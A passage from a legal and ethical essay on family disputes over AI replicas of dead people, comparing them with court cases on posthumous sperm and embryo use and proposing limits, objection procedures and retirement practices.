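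I think the most serious objection to balancing is that it treats the dead person's wishes as just one interest among several. Mary Sue and Junior Davis could both tell a court what they wanted, but a dead man can't. If a judge simply weighs everyone's interests, his widow's distress, if great enough, could outweigh his written refusal.

A court can largely avoid this by following the order of inquiry in *Davis*. The judge would first apply the dead person's clear instruction and weigh interests only on questions it left open. An instruction such as "No replica of me" would end the dispute. If the instruction were "My wife may have one," the judge would decide only the remaining questions, such as whether she may use his letters to his sister.

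This works less well when the man said nothing. His privacy and reputation still deserve weight, but the judge would hear about them only from relatives who have their own reasons for wanting or opposing the replica. The court could appoint someone with no stake in the outcome to argue on his behalf, as courts sometimes do for children, but that person would have to rely on the same messages and memories as the family.

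## What courts did when someone who provided sperm, eggs or embryos had died

Courts have sometimes had to work out what a dead person wanted from the accounts of relatives who each had a stake in the answer. Some of these cases concerned sperm or embryos the person had left in storage. They resemble replica disputes more closely than divorce cases do, because the person with the best claim can't testify, and the people in court are often a partner, adult children or parents, the same people who would fight over a replica. In a divorce, both progenitors are alive, and the one who objects is usually trying not to become a parent.

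### A partner against two adult children

William Kane, a Los Angeles businessman, took his own life in October 1991, aged 48. He had lived with Deborah Hecht for about five years and had two college-age children from an earlier marriage. In his last weeks he stored 15 vials of sperm and made a will leaving them to Hecht. He also wrote to his children that he hoped she would decide to "have a child by me after my death".

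The children wanted the sperm destroyed. They argued that a child would never know its father, that its birth would disrupt their family, and that they didn't want to worry about a half-sibling for the rest of their lives. They also claimed that their father had been of unsound mind and that Hecht had unduly influenced him. The trial judge ordered the sperm destroyed. When Hecht's lawyer asked for the legal basis, the judge replied, "It really does not matter, does it?" and said an appeals court would have to settle the question.

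In *Hecht v. Superior Court* (1993), Presiding Justice Lillie set the order aside. She held that Kane had "an interest, in the nature of ownership" in the sperm when he died, because he had the authority to decide whether anyone used it to have a child. The sperm was therefore part of his estate, though she declined to apply the ordinary rules on gifts. She found no public policy against a woman using a dead man's sperm, whether or not they had married. She also found no legal or factual basis for the children's claim that the birth of a half-sibling would violate their right to family integrity.

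Lillie didn't decide who should get the sperm, because the dispute over the will was still unresolved. In a footnote, she wrote that a court should weigh the parties' interests, as in *Davis*, only if it couldn't find out what Kane wanted or if he hadn't wanted Hecht to have his child.

Hecht had agreed to a settlement that gave her 20% of the estate and the children 80%. The Los Angeles Times' *Lover Wins Custody of Dead Man's Sperm* recounts that a judge applied the same percentage to the sperm, so in 1995 she received three vials. Dividing the sperm like money left the other 12 vials in dispute with the two children, who wanted to destroy them, although the man who stored them had wanted them kept.

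Hecht got the other 12 vials in 1997, after an appeals court remarked that Kane's intent was unusually clear. California's supreme court ordered that later opinion unpublished, so it isn't a precedent. By then Hecht was almost 42, and her doctor put her chance of pregnancy at about 20% per attempt, roughly half what it would have been several years earlier.

The court ultimately gave little weight to the children's distress, but it did need to address their claim of undue influence. The same would apply if a son said that his dying father signed up for a replica only because a new partner pressed him. The son's dislike of the replica is a weak reason to stop it, but a court should hear his evidence about whether the wish was really his father's.

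### A widow against her husband's signed form

Joseph and Iris Kievernagel had been married for ten years when he died in a helicopter crash in July 2005. He hadn't wanted children but agreed to fertility treatment because she did. According to their marriage counselor, he believed she would divorce him if he refused. The clinic had him store a back-up sample of sperm and gave him a form asking whether, if he died, the sample should be given to his wife or discarded. Iris filled in the form and chose to have the sample discarded, and Joseph initialed that choice and signed the form.

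In *Estate of Kievernagel* (2008), Iris Kievernagel asked for a vial of her late husband Joseph's frozen sperm, and his parents objected. The California Court of Appeal ruled against her, holding that when only one person has supplied the reproductive material, that person's intent must control what happens to it.

Iris had asked the court to apply the balancing test from *Davis*. The judges answered that Mary Sue and Junior Davis had both contributed to their embryos, so that court had two people's reproductive rights to weigh. Here, only Joseph had supplied the sperm. The judges found that Iris had no competing right, because she could still have a child with someone else's sperm if Joseph's was discarded. They allowed one exception, for a woman who could show that she could become pregnant only with her dead husband's sperm.

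Iris also argued that Joseph's right to privacy had ended when he died, so only hers had to be considered. If that were correct, every refusal would lapse when the person who made it died.

Lillie's footnote had left open the possibility that a court could weigh a woman's wish for a child against a dead man's refusal. After *Kievernagel*, his refusal decides the matter unless the exception applies.

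The court ruled for Joseph's parents without weighing their feelings against Iris's. They said their son hadn't wanted to father a child after his death, and the box he had initialed on the form supported this. If he had initialed the other box, their objection would presumably have failed.

The form was also better evidence than the ones in *A.Z. v. B.Z.*, where a Massachusetts husband signed blank forms and his wife filled in answers that favored her. Iris had filled in an answer that went against her later claim. She said Joseph never read the form, but the appeal judges had no transcript of the hearing and had to accept the lower court's finding about his intent. Their opinion is therefore more useful for deciding which question a court should ask than for answering it. The judges also left open what should happen when nobody can determine the donor's intent, and expressed no view about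 embryos.

### Four grandparents and four embryos

Shen Jie and Liu Xi, a married couple from Yixing in eastern China, had four frozen embryos at a hospital in Nanjing when they died in a car crash in March 2013. *Parents of dead couple granted embryos* (Cang, 2014) reported that doctors had scheduled the embryo transfer for five days after the crash. Shen and Liu were both only children, and their parents wanted a grandchild.

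The hospital wouldn't release the embryos. The Library of Congress's *A Legal Battle Over Frozen Embryos in China* (2018) explains that the grandparents thought suing the hospital was "too risky", so one pair of grandparents sued the other and brought the hospital in as a third party. The first court rejected the claim, partly because embryos can develop into lives and so people can't inherit them like ordinary property.

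In September 2014 the Wuxi Intermediate People's Court reversed that decision and gave the four grandparents joint control. It called an embryo "a transitional existence with the potential to develop into life". It reasoned that the grandparents had the closest interest in the embryos, and that control over them might ease the pain of losing an only child in old age. The court held that the health ministry's rules against surrogacy bound hospitals but couldn't take away the grandparents' rights under private law.

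The hospital agreed to hand over the embryos only if another hospital would accept them, and no Chinese hospital could. According to *Surrogacy gives parents chance to have a longed-for grandson* (Li, 2018), the families paid an agency 300,000 yuan, about $44,000, to move the embryos to Laos and find a surrogate mother. She carried the child there and traveled to Guangzhou to give birth in December 2017. The boy's paternal grandfather was raising him.

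The court based its decision on the grandparents' grief and family ties, not on an instruction from the couple. Shen and Liu clearly wanted a child, but they had expected to raise it themselves. Zhao and Lin (2026) argue in *Disputes over frozen embryos in China* that nobody can inherit another person's will to reproduce, so relatives who use the embryos are carrying out their own wish. Zhao and Lin would let heirs preserve embryos or make other decisions about them, but not use them to have a child.

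This criticism applies more strongly to replicas, because a replica keeps speaking for the dead person, while a grandchild grows up to speak for himself. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), an article on digital duplicates in Holocaust testimony, raises the question of what should happen if the next of kin consent to a duplicate and then use it to promote a political cause the person was known to oppose. A court that considered only the relatives' grief would have no reason to object to that use.

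Joint control was also easy to order because the two families wanted the same thing. If one pair of grandparents had wanted to destroy the embryos, the order would have given neither pair a way to proceed. The order also did little to control what happened next. The court told the grandparents to obey the law, and they arranged abroad what no Chinese hospital could do for them. A judge who gives a widow control of her husband's recordings should therefore decide at the same time what she may make from them.

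### What 94 Chinese disputes add

Caixin Global's *Marriage Fraud Exposes Holes in China's Reproductive Rules* (2026) reports that Chinese courts still follow the Yixing case and treat embryos as a "special ethical object" between a person and a thing. Zhao and Lin studied how courts decide disputes over frozen embryos by collecting 94 of them from a public database of judgments, with case numbers from 2013 to 2025.

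| Kind of dispute | Cases | Cases in which the claimant won something |
|---|---|---|
| A couple wanted embryos back during their marriage | 63 | 59 |
| A spouse wanted to continue treatment after the other died or disappeared | 24 | 21 |
| Relatives claimed embryos after a death | 3 | 3 |
| A former spouse wanted embryos after a divorce | 1 | 1 |
| Family background unclear | 3 | 3 |

Claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 87 of the 94 cases. Only three cases, including Yixing, were kinship claims after a death, and most of the others involved couples trying to get their embryos back from a hospital. The high success rate is therefore almost no help in predicting how a Chinese court would choose between a widow and a daughter.

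The 24 cases about continuing treatment are more useful, because they show judges deciding whether a person's consent remains valid after death. In 2017 a court in Shandong refused to order a transfer for a widow. Her contract required both spouses' signatures, which she could no longer get, and the court also considered the rule against treating single women. In 2021 a court in Xinjiang ruled for a widow, reasoning that she was continuing a project she had begun with her husband, unlike an unmarried woman starting a new one. His relatives supported her. Courts ordered the transfer in 19 of the 24 cases, including all six with case numbers from 2023 to 2025. Zhao and Lin warn that such a small selection can't establish a national trend.

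In the Shandong case the husband had never refused, but his death had the same effect as a refusal.

### Presuming consent or requiring it

The Xinjiang court came close to presuming that the husband would have agreed. In *Creating Life After Death* (2018), the legal scholar Shelly Simana argued for presuming consent to posthumous reproduction when the dead person had not given it beforehand.

One reason to presume consent is that few people plan for an early death. A man who has gone to a fertility clinic with his wife for two years has shown that he wants a child with her. A legal requirement for a document he never thought of signing may defeat his wish as well as hers. Under a presumption of consent, he can still refuse in advance.

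English law is stricter and requires written consent. *Ethical and Legal Considerations in Posthumous Oocyte Retrieval for Minor Girls* describes how Stephen Blood told his wife, Diane, that he wanted children with her, then fell into a coma with meningitis. Doctors retrieved his sperm, but she couldn't use it in England because he hadn't consented in writing. The Court of Appeal eventually let her take it to Belgium, where the treatment was legal. If her account of his wishes was right, the rule doesn't seem to have protected anyone in her case.

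Joseph Kievernagel's case is the best argument against presuming consent, because it shows that even a man who is eager to raise a child may not want one to be born after he dies. He was married, in fertility treatment and had stored sperm for his wife's use, so to an outsider it would have seemed safe for a court to presume his consent. If the clinic's form hadn't covered what should happen after his death, that presumption could have made him the father of a child he didn't want.

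Germany forbids posthumous reproduction, and some of the experts interviewed in *Ethical perspectives of fertility preservation through experts’ opinions* would keep the ban. Others would allow posthumous reproduction if the person had explicitly consented, and one suggested a document similar to a living will. Another would allow it if the couple had already begun planning a family.

Lillie describes a 1984 French case about Alain Parpalaix, who had testicular cancer and stored sperm without leaving instructions. He married his partner, Corinne, two days before he died. The court asked whether he had clearly intended her to have his child, and accepted the testimony of Corinne and his parents that he had. This approach avoids both a fixed presumption and a strict requirement for written instructions. But all the witnesses were on the same side, which won't be true when a family is fighting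 over a replica.

Presumed consent is most convincing when the couple had already begun treatment and the surviving partner wants to continue it, and much less so when a dead man's parents want a grandchild he never discussed with them.

A replica project can also be under way when someone dies. If a woman has recorded 200 of the 300 phrases a company needs to copy her voice, her husband has good reason to think she would want him to finish the replica. But most replicas are made from things people wrote for other purposes, such as texts to their families about dinner and train times, whereas stored sperm has few uses besides having a child. Twenty years of messages to his wife may show that a man loved her without showing that he ever took a step toward a replica. The strongest reason for presuming consent to posthumous reproduction, that the person had already begun the process, is therefore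 usually missing for replicas.

California also varies the proof it requires with what is at stake. In *Kievernagel*, the court only had to decide what Joseph had more likely than not intended. State law requires clear and convincing evidence that a parent agreed in writing to the use of their genetic material before a child conceived after that parent's death can inherit. A court could similarly accept credible testimony about the dead person's wishes for a private replica, but require written consent before anyone sells access to it.

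### Where the comparison with replicas holds and where it fails

| | Stored sperm | Frozen embryo | AI replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the material | One person | Two people | The dead person, often with others |
| What its use can create | A child | A child | New text, speech or video |
| How often people can use it | Until the vials run out | Once | As often as they like, in any number of copies |
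| Whether people can reverse its use | Not after a birth | Not after a birth | Partly |
| Whether it can make someone a genetic parent | Yes | Yes | No |

The possibility of a child explains much of the caution in the reproductive cases. Kane's children worried about having a half-sibling, and Zhao and Lin want courts to consider evidence about a future child's welfare. Creating a replica doesn't add a child to the family. The Hastings Center observes that if an AI ghost isn't a person, deleting it doesn't kill anyone, though someone who deletes it might feel like a murderer. A judge can consider that feeling as a harm to the user but doesn't need to protect the replica for its own sake.

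The number of copies matters because courts must choose between claimants when material is scarce. Kane's children and Hecht could not all have what they wanted done with the same vial. The Yixing grandparents could share control because there were only four embryos, all in one hospital. Relatives can copy a replica's files, so a court need not award them to one person. But copying also makes a refusal harder to enforce. A sperm bank can carry out a man's refusal by discarding his vials, while an order to delete one replica does not remove a copy on someone else's laptop.

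Because recordings can be copied, it is also harder to argue that a claimant will lose her last chance at a replica. Each failed attempt left Hecht with fewer vials, and the years of litigation further reduced her chances of conceiving. A widow who waits for a decision about a replica loses time with it, but the recordings will still be usable if someone keeps them safe.

A court can also revise its decision about a replica, although it can't undo conversations that have already taken place. It could let a widow use one for six months and then hear from her daughter again, which would make no sense for a pregnancy. Some recent Chinese rulings attach conditions, such as releasing embryos only to a qualified medical institution, but those conditions govern how the embryos are handled before anyone uses them. With a replica, a judge can set conditions on the use itself, and so has less reason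 to choose between full permission and a complete ban.

The right not to become a parent has no exact equivalent for AI replicas. The closest is a person's interest in not being made to say things they never said. That interest is real, but it doesn't deserve the special weight that courts give to avoiding unwanted parenthood.

### Whether shared records make a replica more like an embryo

If a replica resembles stored sperm, *Kievernagel* suggests that the dead person's intent alone should control it. If it resembles an embryo, other people who supplied material may also have a say. A widow could argue that her husband's texts were half of a conversation with her, and that a replica trained on them comes from both spouses.

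She would be right about some of the material. Shi and DiFranzo argue that reviewing shared records separately prevents the dead person's consent from being applied to other people's data. A husband's consent to a replica of himself doesn't cover the use of his sister's letters.

Yet one contributor can withdraw more easily from a replica than from an embryo. Nobody can remove the egg from an embryo without destroying it, but a family can usually build the replica without the sister's letters. If a company has already trained a model on the letters, removing their influence may be difficult, but the company can train a new model without them.

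The two contributors to an embryo also face the same consequence, since both would become genetic parents. But the replica doesn't imitate the sister, so her claim still covers only her letters. Zhao and Lin cite the legal scholars Chan and Quigley, who similarly doubt that an interest in one's genetic information alone justifies a veto over the use of an embryo.

The embryo comparison is stronger when a replica is built almost entirely from shared material. Suppose a woman builds a replica of her late partner entirely from their private messages, and it talks about her illness, their arguments and their sex life. If his brother wanted a copy, she should be able to refuse, because it would also expose her private life, and editing couldn't remove that while keeping the replica of him.

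So most replicas are more like sperm than embryos, except that other contributors should also have a right to protect their own material. If, unusually, the contributions can't be separated, each contributor should be able to veto that version of the replica.

### Which parts of the reasoning carry over

The rule in *Kievernagel* applies best to AI replicas. If a man clearly refused a replica, his widow's need for comfort shouldn't outweigh his refusal. The rule doesn't depend on sparing him the burdens of fatherhood, since Joseph Kievernagel was dead and would never have borne them. The judges did call sperm a unique type of property because it can produce life, and a critic could argue that they protected his choice only for that reason. But they also relied on the law of organ donation, which lets people refuse to give any part of their body after death even though no child is at stake.

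The California courts gave weight to what Joseph's parents said their son had wanted, but not to what Kane's children themselves wanted. That supports asking for evidence of a father's wishes when his daughter claims to speak for him.

Neither the *Davis* presumption nor the special concern for a last chance to have a genetic child carries over, since both depend on parenthood.

These cases are least useful when the dead person expressed no wishes. Lillie wrote in a footnote that a court should then weigh the survivors' interests, but she never had to do it. The Yixing court did rely on the survivors' grief, but all four grandparents wanted the same outcome. A widow and a daughter who disagree may both be grieving, so a judge can't decide between them on grief alone.

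## Setting limits on a replica and giving others a way to object

A daughter who objects to a replica of her father may mainly mind hearing his cloned voice, or strangers hearing it. Her mother may only want to exchange text messages with the replica. In that case, allowing a private text replica and forbidding everything else would give both women most of what they want. Limits only help if they address the actual objection, so anyone settling the dispute should ask the daughter what she minds before proposing any.

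### Which objections each limit meets

Keeping a replica private addresses the objection that strangers will mistake its invented words for the dead person's own. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, describe a similar condition called contextual integrity, which restricts digital duplicates to appropriate settings. But a private replica can become public later, as Joaquin Oliver's did, so the limit should also cover clips of the replica and interviews with it.

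Restricting a replica to text prevents it from phoning relatives in the dead man's voice and makes it harder to mistake for him, but the replica can still produce sentences he never wrote. If he and his daughter mostly texted each other, a text replica may upset her as much as a voice replica would.

A replica that uses only recorded words avoids the objection to invented speech. Shi and DiFranzo describe the "Dadbot" that James Vlahos made after his father, John, received a terminal diagnosis. Vlahos recorded about twelve hours of interviews, then used software that matched users' questions to scripted replies, stories and edited audio. It sometimes failed to answer, which at least showed users where the material ran out. But even a genuine recording can mislead when software plays it in reply to a new question. For example, a father who once said "of course I forgive you" about a broken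 window may not have forgiven his son's gambling.

Spitale and Germani suggest either limiting avatars to the person's recorded words or giving families a veto over the output. A family can check a script, but it can't approve every sentence of a live conversation. The veto also needs a rule for when relatives disagree.

Removing shared records protects a friend who doesn't want her letters in the replica. But the widow can still tell the replica about the friend's divorce, and the replica may then bring it up. The friend may also need a ban on the topic.

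Limiting a replica to named users protects people who never want to meet it. Spitale and Germani give the example of a domestic abuse survivor who comes across an AI version of their abuser. But a named user can still repeat what the replica said ("Dad told me last night he's disappointed in you"). The limit also can't stop relatives from asking one another why they aren't talking to Dad's bot, a situation Spitale and Germani imagine.

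Review dates suit families who can't predict how they will feel. They also let the family check whether the company has changed the model. But a widow who relies on the replica must defend it again at each review. The family could reduce this burden by agreeing to consider only what has changed since the last review.

An end date addresses the fear that a replica will outlast everyone who could correct it. But it doesn't help anyone the replica distresses now, and the widow may dread the date.

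A provider can use software to enforce some of these limits, such as the list of users, the end date or a ban on voice. Others, such as not repeating the replica's remarks at dinner, depend on the widow keeping her word. If she runs the replica on her own computer, all of the limits depend on her keeping her word.

Limits on a replica cannot satisfy a daughter who thinks nobody should imitate her father at all, so someone still has to accept or reject her objection under one of the rules for deciding.

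### Separate replicas and rival versions

If two brothers remember their father differently, making separate replicas means they don't have to agree on one version of him, but they may then use the replicas against each other. If they disagree about selling the family house, one may get an answer from his replica that favors selling, and the other an answer that favors keeping it, because each asked the question in his own way.

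The family can reduce this danger by agreeing that no replica counts as evidence of what the father wanted, and that neither brother will call his version the official one. Each replica should also carry a note of who made it and from what material. These rules matter more if the replicas become public, because an outsider who hears only one won't know the other exists.

A shared archive of real material gives everyone something to check the replicas against. Robin Williams's children did something similar in August 2026, when they reopened his official Instagram account to publish verified photographs, videos and memories and to counter AI copies of him, according to Izvestia's *Дети Робина Уильямса решили защитить его образ от ИИ-подделок* (2026). A family's archive could be a folder of original letters and recordings that nobody may edit.

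Separate versions shouldn't be the automatic compromise, though, because they make things worse for a sibling who opposes any replica.

### A procedure for handling objections

Limits on a replica need a procedure for handling disputes, because people will disagree about whether it has broken them. Shi and DiFranzo propose most of the steps below as part of their account of relational authority.

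The procedure starts with a record of authority, which the maker completes before the replica runs. It states the maker's relationship to the dead person, whether that person took part, and what gives the maker a right to use the material. A relative would need to check different things for a replica "made from interviews he recorded for this purpose" than for one "made by his son from uploaded messages." The record can stay private as long as the people affected can see it.

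The maker or provider then notifies close relatives, the executor and anyone whose messages the replica uses. The notice should describe the plan without including a voice sample, because nobody should have to hear a replica to object to it.

If someone objects, the provider pauses the disputed part. An objection to the cloned voice needn't stop the text messages. For a private replica already in use, the pause should be short, perhaps thirty days, and the same objection shouldn't trigger another pause. Otherwise the objector could keep the replica paused by complaining every month. A public replica, or one that nobody has built yet, can reasonably stay on hold until the dispute is decided. The provider should also save the disputed version, since both sides may need to show what it produced.

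A named person then reviews the objection, preferably someone the dead person chose or someone both sides trust, rather than an employee of the provider. The reviewer should look first for the dead person's instructions, then consider whether limiting the replica would resolve the objection, and give written reasons for the decision. Companies that charge a few dollars a month could rarely afford a hearing, so most reviews would have to rely on documents.

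The reviewer should choose the smallest change that fixes the problem, such as having the provider correct a false memory, take out a letter or switch off the voice. Shutting down the whole replica makes sense if the dead person refused one, or if no smaller change would work.

Either side should be able to appeal to someone who took no part in the first decision. The appeal could be limited to new evidence or an instruction that the first reviewer overlooked, to keep a family from arguing indefinitely.

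Export and deletion need separate steps. Shi and DiFranzo point out that deletion without export can force people to choose between depending on the provider and losing their source material. Canceling a subscription may leave the data on the company's servers. If the daughter wins, her mother should still get the home videos back before the provider deletes the replica. The provider should also state what happens to backups and to anything it generated from the files.

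Nobody has yet tested whether this procedure helps grieving families, and a formal process could make a quarrel worse. The procedure also works only if the provider cooperates.

### What 93 systems tell an outsider

Shi and DiFranzo's audit suggests that few companies publish a procedure like this. One researcher read the public pages of 93 systems, including their terms, help pages, prices and app-store listings, and classified each system using a fixed list of questions. Information counted as "thin" if it was absent, ambiguous, generic or dependent on who was asking.

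| Information rated thin | All 93 systems | The 53 systems about dead people | The 73 systems left after removing doubtful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or authority | 82 | 51 | 64 |
| Objection or redress | 82 | 49 | 62 |
| Deletion or export | 77 | 45 | 58 |

Of the 93 systems, 53 relied on the uploader's own assertion that they had a right to represent a person or animal. Fourteen emphasized people recording or creating a representation of themselves while alive, 11 described identity checks, and three relied on a contract with an organization. The other 12 left unclear how they established this right.

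The 93 systems included 29 afterlife services and 24 static memorial sites for people, 17 pet memorial or AI services, 17 persona or companion platforms, and 6 tools for imitating voices or appearances. Because not all of them were AI replicas of dead people, the totals don't show how the typical griefbot company behaves, but the results for the 53 systems about dead people were no better.

The figure for objections also depends on what counts as thin. Eleven systems described a clear process for impersonation complaints or takedowns, 52 had only a generic way to report a problem, 12 gave just an email address, and 18 showed no route at all. Accepting a generic report form as adequate would reduce the number of inadequate systems from 82 to 30. Shi and DiFranzo's stricter standard is reasonable for family disputes, because a sister who objects through a generic form rarely learns what evidence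 she needs or whether the replica will keep running while she waits.

One person did most of the classifying, so the audit doesn't show whether a second person would have agreed. The searches were mostly in English, so the results can't be used to describe the markets in China or South Korea. But removing the 20 systems with the least reliable information barely changed the results, and the share with thin consent or authority stayed at 88%.

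The audit of public documents measures what a relative without an account can find out, which may be all the information an objector has. The researchers opened no accounts and sent no complaints, so a provider may handle objections better or worse than its documents suggest. The audit also can't show whether a company deletes data or whether anyone has suffered harm. To better test company conduct, Shi and DiFranzo suggest sending many providers the same objections and deletion requests and recording what happens.

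### How large platforms respond to families

Large platforms have had to handle replicas of people whose families never used their services. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) announced the video app Sora on September 30, 2025. Users could control videos of themselves, but could also make videos of dead celebrities without anyone's consent. OpenAI's early rule let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask the company to block a likeness. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025), the company didn't explain how recent a death had to be.

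Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025) reports that within three weeks of Sora's launch, fake videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police. His daughter Bernice asked people to stop, his estate complained, and OpenAI blocked videos of him. King died in 1968, so the block was not limited to recent deaths. OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that estates should have ultimate control.

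In a joint statement quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI and the estate said public figures "and their families" should have control. Yet the people who could request a block were "authorized representatives or estate owners", who aren't always family. Zelda Williams, for example, might have needed help from the foundation that holds the rights in her father's likeness.

*Forgiveness Before Permission*, a University of Miami Law Review article, objects that Sora's opt-out came after most of the damage was done. That seems fair, since blocking new videos doesn't remove copies that people have posted elsewhere. Requiring permission first would have avoided this, but it would also have let an estate stop satire and criticism that the family disliked.

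YouTube normally requires people to file their own privacy complaints, but it lets a close family member complain on behalf of someone who has died. In reviewing a complaint, it considers whether the AI content is realistic, whether its maker has labeled it, whether viewers can identify the person, and whether it has value as parody or serves the public interest. YouTube may give the uploader time to trim or blur the video, and it makes the final decision.

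This gives a daughter a way to object to a stranger's video of her father. It helps her much less if her brother posted the video and their mother approved it, because all three are close family and the guidelines have no rule for choosing between them.

Families also have to find the videos. YouTube has a tool that looks for AI-altered faces in newly uploaded videos, but people must enroll with their own government ID and a short video of their face, so a family can't enroll someone who has already died. If a creator enrolled while alive, the managers of their channel could perhaps keep using the tool, because YouTube stores the data for up to three years after the person last signed in.

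Complaining about one video at a time may be hopeless when the dead person is very famous. Dolly Parton died on August 25, 2026, and AI images, videos and songs soon appeared among the tributes. Novak (2026), in *Dolly Parton's Sister Asks People to Stop Posting AI Slop*, reports a public appeal by her sister Stella and recalls that Parton said in 2023, "I hope nobody can ever replicate me or what I do." Parton's statement is useful evidence of her wishes, but a platform that waits for complaints doesn't act on it until someone finds and reports each video.

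Platform rules can also lapse when the product closes. OpenAI closed the Sora app on April 26, 2026. In October, 凤凰网's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026) reported that OpenAI was negotiating to let a startup adapt the model for film-makers. The two sides had not settled whether the startup would receive the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If the deal goes ahead, a family that persuaded OpenAI to block a likeness should ask whether the block will bind the startup.

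### Haneman's right to delete the data

If objections come only after a replica appears, the family has to do the work. *The Law of Digital Resurrection* (Haneman, 2025) proposes acting earlier by giving the dead a right to have the data used to make replicas deleted, but not a right to control replicas through a will. Haneman thinks existing law is probably enough to deal with unauthorized commercial replicas.

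An executor would presumably exercise the right, for example by asking a company to delete a dead woman's emails or voice recordings. This is practical because the executor can act soon after the death and nobody has to judge whether a chatbot sounds enough like her. It also leaves people free to write a play about her.

Deletion can't remove the texts on her husband's phone or her friends' videos, though, and it may not affect a model that a company has already trained.

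The more serious objection is that a right of deletion can let an estate override other mourners. Suppose the woman's son is her executor, hates the idea of a replica, and has her account deleted. Her husband then loses the chance to make one, and perhaps also twenty years of letters that he only wanted to read. If the account held the only copies, nobody can restore them, whereas a wrongly permitted replica can be switched off later.

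Haneman could answer that the right belongs to the dead woman and that her son only carries it out. That is a good answer if she asked for deletion, but if she left no instruction, the son's own preference decides the matter unless the law restricts him. Pareja reviews a related proposal for privacy after death, which would allow exceptions for public grieving and commemoration, limit how long the protection lasts, and restrict claims people make for money.

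A safer version of Haneman's right would let an executor delete material only if the dead person had instructed it. Without that instruction, the executor could lock the account against replica-making until the family agreed or someone decided the dispute. Meanwhile, relatives could copy the letters addressed to them, but only to read. This would still require trust, because a son who receives a copy to read can also upload it.

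### Retiring a replica

Even a replica that nobody disputes will eventually stop running. According to *Bytes the Dust* (Barnhart, Comerci and Braun, 2025), this may happen because the storage decays, the replica has finished its task, the mourners no longer need it, or the last of them dies.

Barnhart and colleagues write that a family can retire a replica by archiving, repurposing or destroying it. Which is appropriate depends partly on whether people regard the replica as a *proxy* or as an *extension of the person*. A proxy is a stand-in that copies someone's style and decisions, and it resembles a possession the person left behind. An extension of the person is closer to what Barnhart and colleagues call an "informational corpse", which would call for more careful archiving, less freedom to repurpose it, and some kind of ceremony before destroying it.

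The distinction helps explain why relatives can react differently to the option to delete a replica. A son who sees his father's replica as an old computer program may delete it without hesitation, while his mother may feel that he has skipped a funeral. But the distinction can't settle their dispute, because they disagree about which description is right. A ceremony is a small concession in that case, since the son can wait a week and let his mother say goodbye even if he thinks the replica is only software.

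Reusing a replica's data requires more caution than the proxy view implies. Barnhart and colleagues mention using the data to develop better replicas, which would be easier to justify if the replica were just an artifact. But the data may include a friend's letters or a wife's messages, and those people keep their claims however the replica is classified. A company should therefore get new permission before reusing the data, and the family shouldn't assume that the company has deleted it just because the replica is "retired".

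Archiving is usually the better choice while relatives still disagree, since they can destroy an archived replica later. But if the dead person asked for the replica to be destroyed, archiving it to comfort the family violates that instruction. Barnhart and colleagues note that someone might want every trace destroyed even if they saw the replica as part of themselves.

The end of Sora shows what an archive may leave out. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised users information about preserving what they had made. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* told them to export their content as soon as possible, because the company would later delete their data permanently. Such an export saves finished videos but not the system that made them. The equivalent for a conversational replica would be a transcript that the widow could reread but not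 continue.

She also needs to get the notice in time. If the account lists only her late husband's email address, the provider may send notice of the deadline to an inbox nobody opens. The family should therefore add a second contact while the replica is still running.

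## One family dispute decided under each rule

The rules are easier to compare when they all apply to one family. The following case is invented.

Anna was a singer who lived in California, and her records still sell. She died without a will. Five years before her death, she signed up with a replica company, uploaded a few recordings and initialed a form naming her daughter, Clara, as "controller" of any replica on its service. The form had no question about what a replica could be used for, and the company never built one. Anna later married Ben. In her last year, she texted a friend that she would hate to become a chatbot, "except maybe for the grandchildren". She had two grandchildren, aged seven and ten, both daughters of her son, David.

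The survivors disagree:

- Ben wants a replica of Anna's voice that he can talk to at home. A record label has also offered to pay for a public replica that would sing new songs, and he would like to accept.
- David would accept a private replica but not a public one.
- Clara and Anna's mother object to both.
- Farid, another friend, has no view on replicas but wants his messages with Anna left out of any that the family makes.

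### What Anna's text message allows

The form shows whom Anna trusted, but not whether she wanted a replica. The Colorado Supreme Court refused to treat starting fertility treatment as automatic consent to every child that might result. Signing up with a replica company is a similarly weak sign of what Anna would have accepted five years later.

Her text message is better evidence of her wishes because it came later, deals with the right subject, and went to a friend who has no stake in the dispute. The family can also read her exact words. They should read the surrounding messages too, since she may have been making fun of one clumsy product.

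As a singer, Anna would probably have minded a machine imitating her voice at least as much as a typed chatbot, though Ben could argue that she objected only to the chatbots. On the evidence of her wishes, both the label's replica and Ben's should therefore be refused. She may have made an exception for the grandchildren, but having the girls in the room would not extend it to Ben.

A private replica for the girls is harder to decide, because "maybe" suggests that Anna hadn't made up her mind. An opt-in rule would forbid it. A relative using substituted judgment could reasonably allow it, but someone would have to choose which relative decides. Spitale and Germani describe a proposal that would accept permission from the next of kin when the dead person gave none, but Anna's next of kin are the people who disagree.

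Ben might reply that private use needs nobody's consent. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* asks whether someone who duplicated a former partner purely for personal use would need that person's consent. Even if consent is unnecessary when the former partner has said nothing, Ben would be duplicating Anna, his wife, who had said she would hate it.

The single-source rule relies on the same evidence and gives Ben the same answer. He might object that a casual text is too vague to count as a refusal. In *Kievernagel*, Iris argued that the law required her husband's intent to be unequivocal, but the California Court of Appeal held it was enough that he had more likely than not wanted the clinic to discard his sperm. Anna more likely than not didn't want to be a chatbot for Ben, which meets that standard. The evidence on whether she wanted to be one for the girls is close to even, and the court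 left open what to do when nobody can determine the donor's intent.

The exception for a widow who has no other way to become pregnant protects a right to have children, so it wouldn't help Ben, even though nobody else's voice will do for him.

Farid's request to leave his messages out of the training material fits this rule well. If they were included, the replica would draw partly on his words, and Anna's intent alone could no longer settle every question about it. Leaving them out protects his privacy and makes the rule easier to apply.

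### How the heirs' shares work out

Ben holds 50% of Anna's right of publicity, Clara and David hold 25% each, and Anna's mother holds nothing. To license the public replica, Ben needs one of the children to join him. Neither will, so he can't give the label valid consent.

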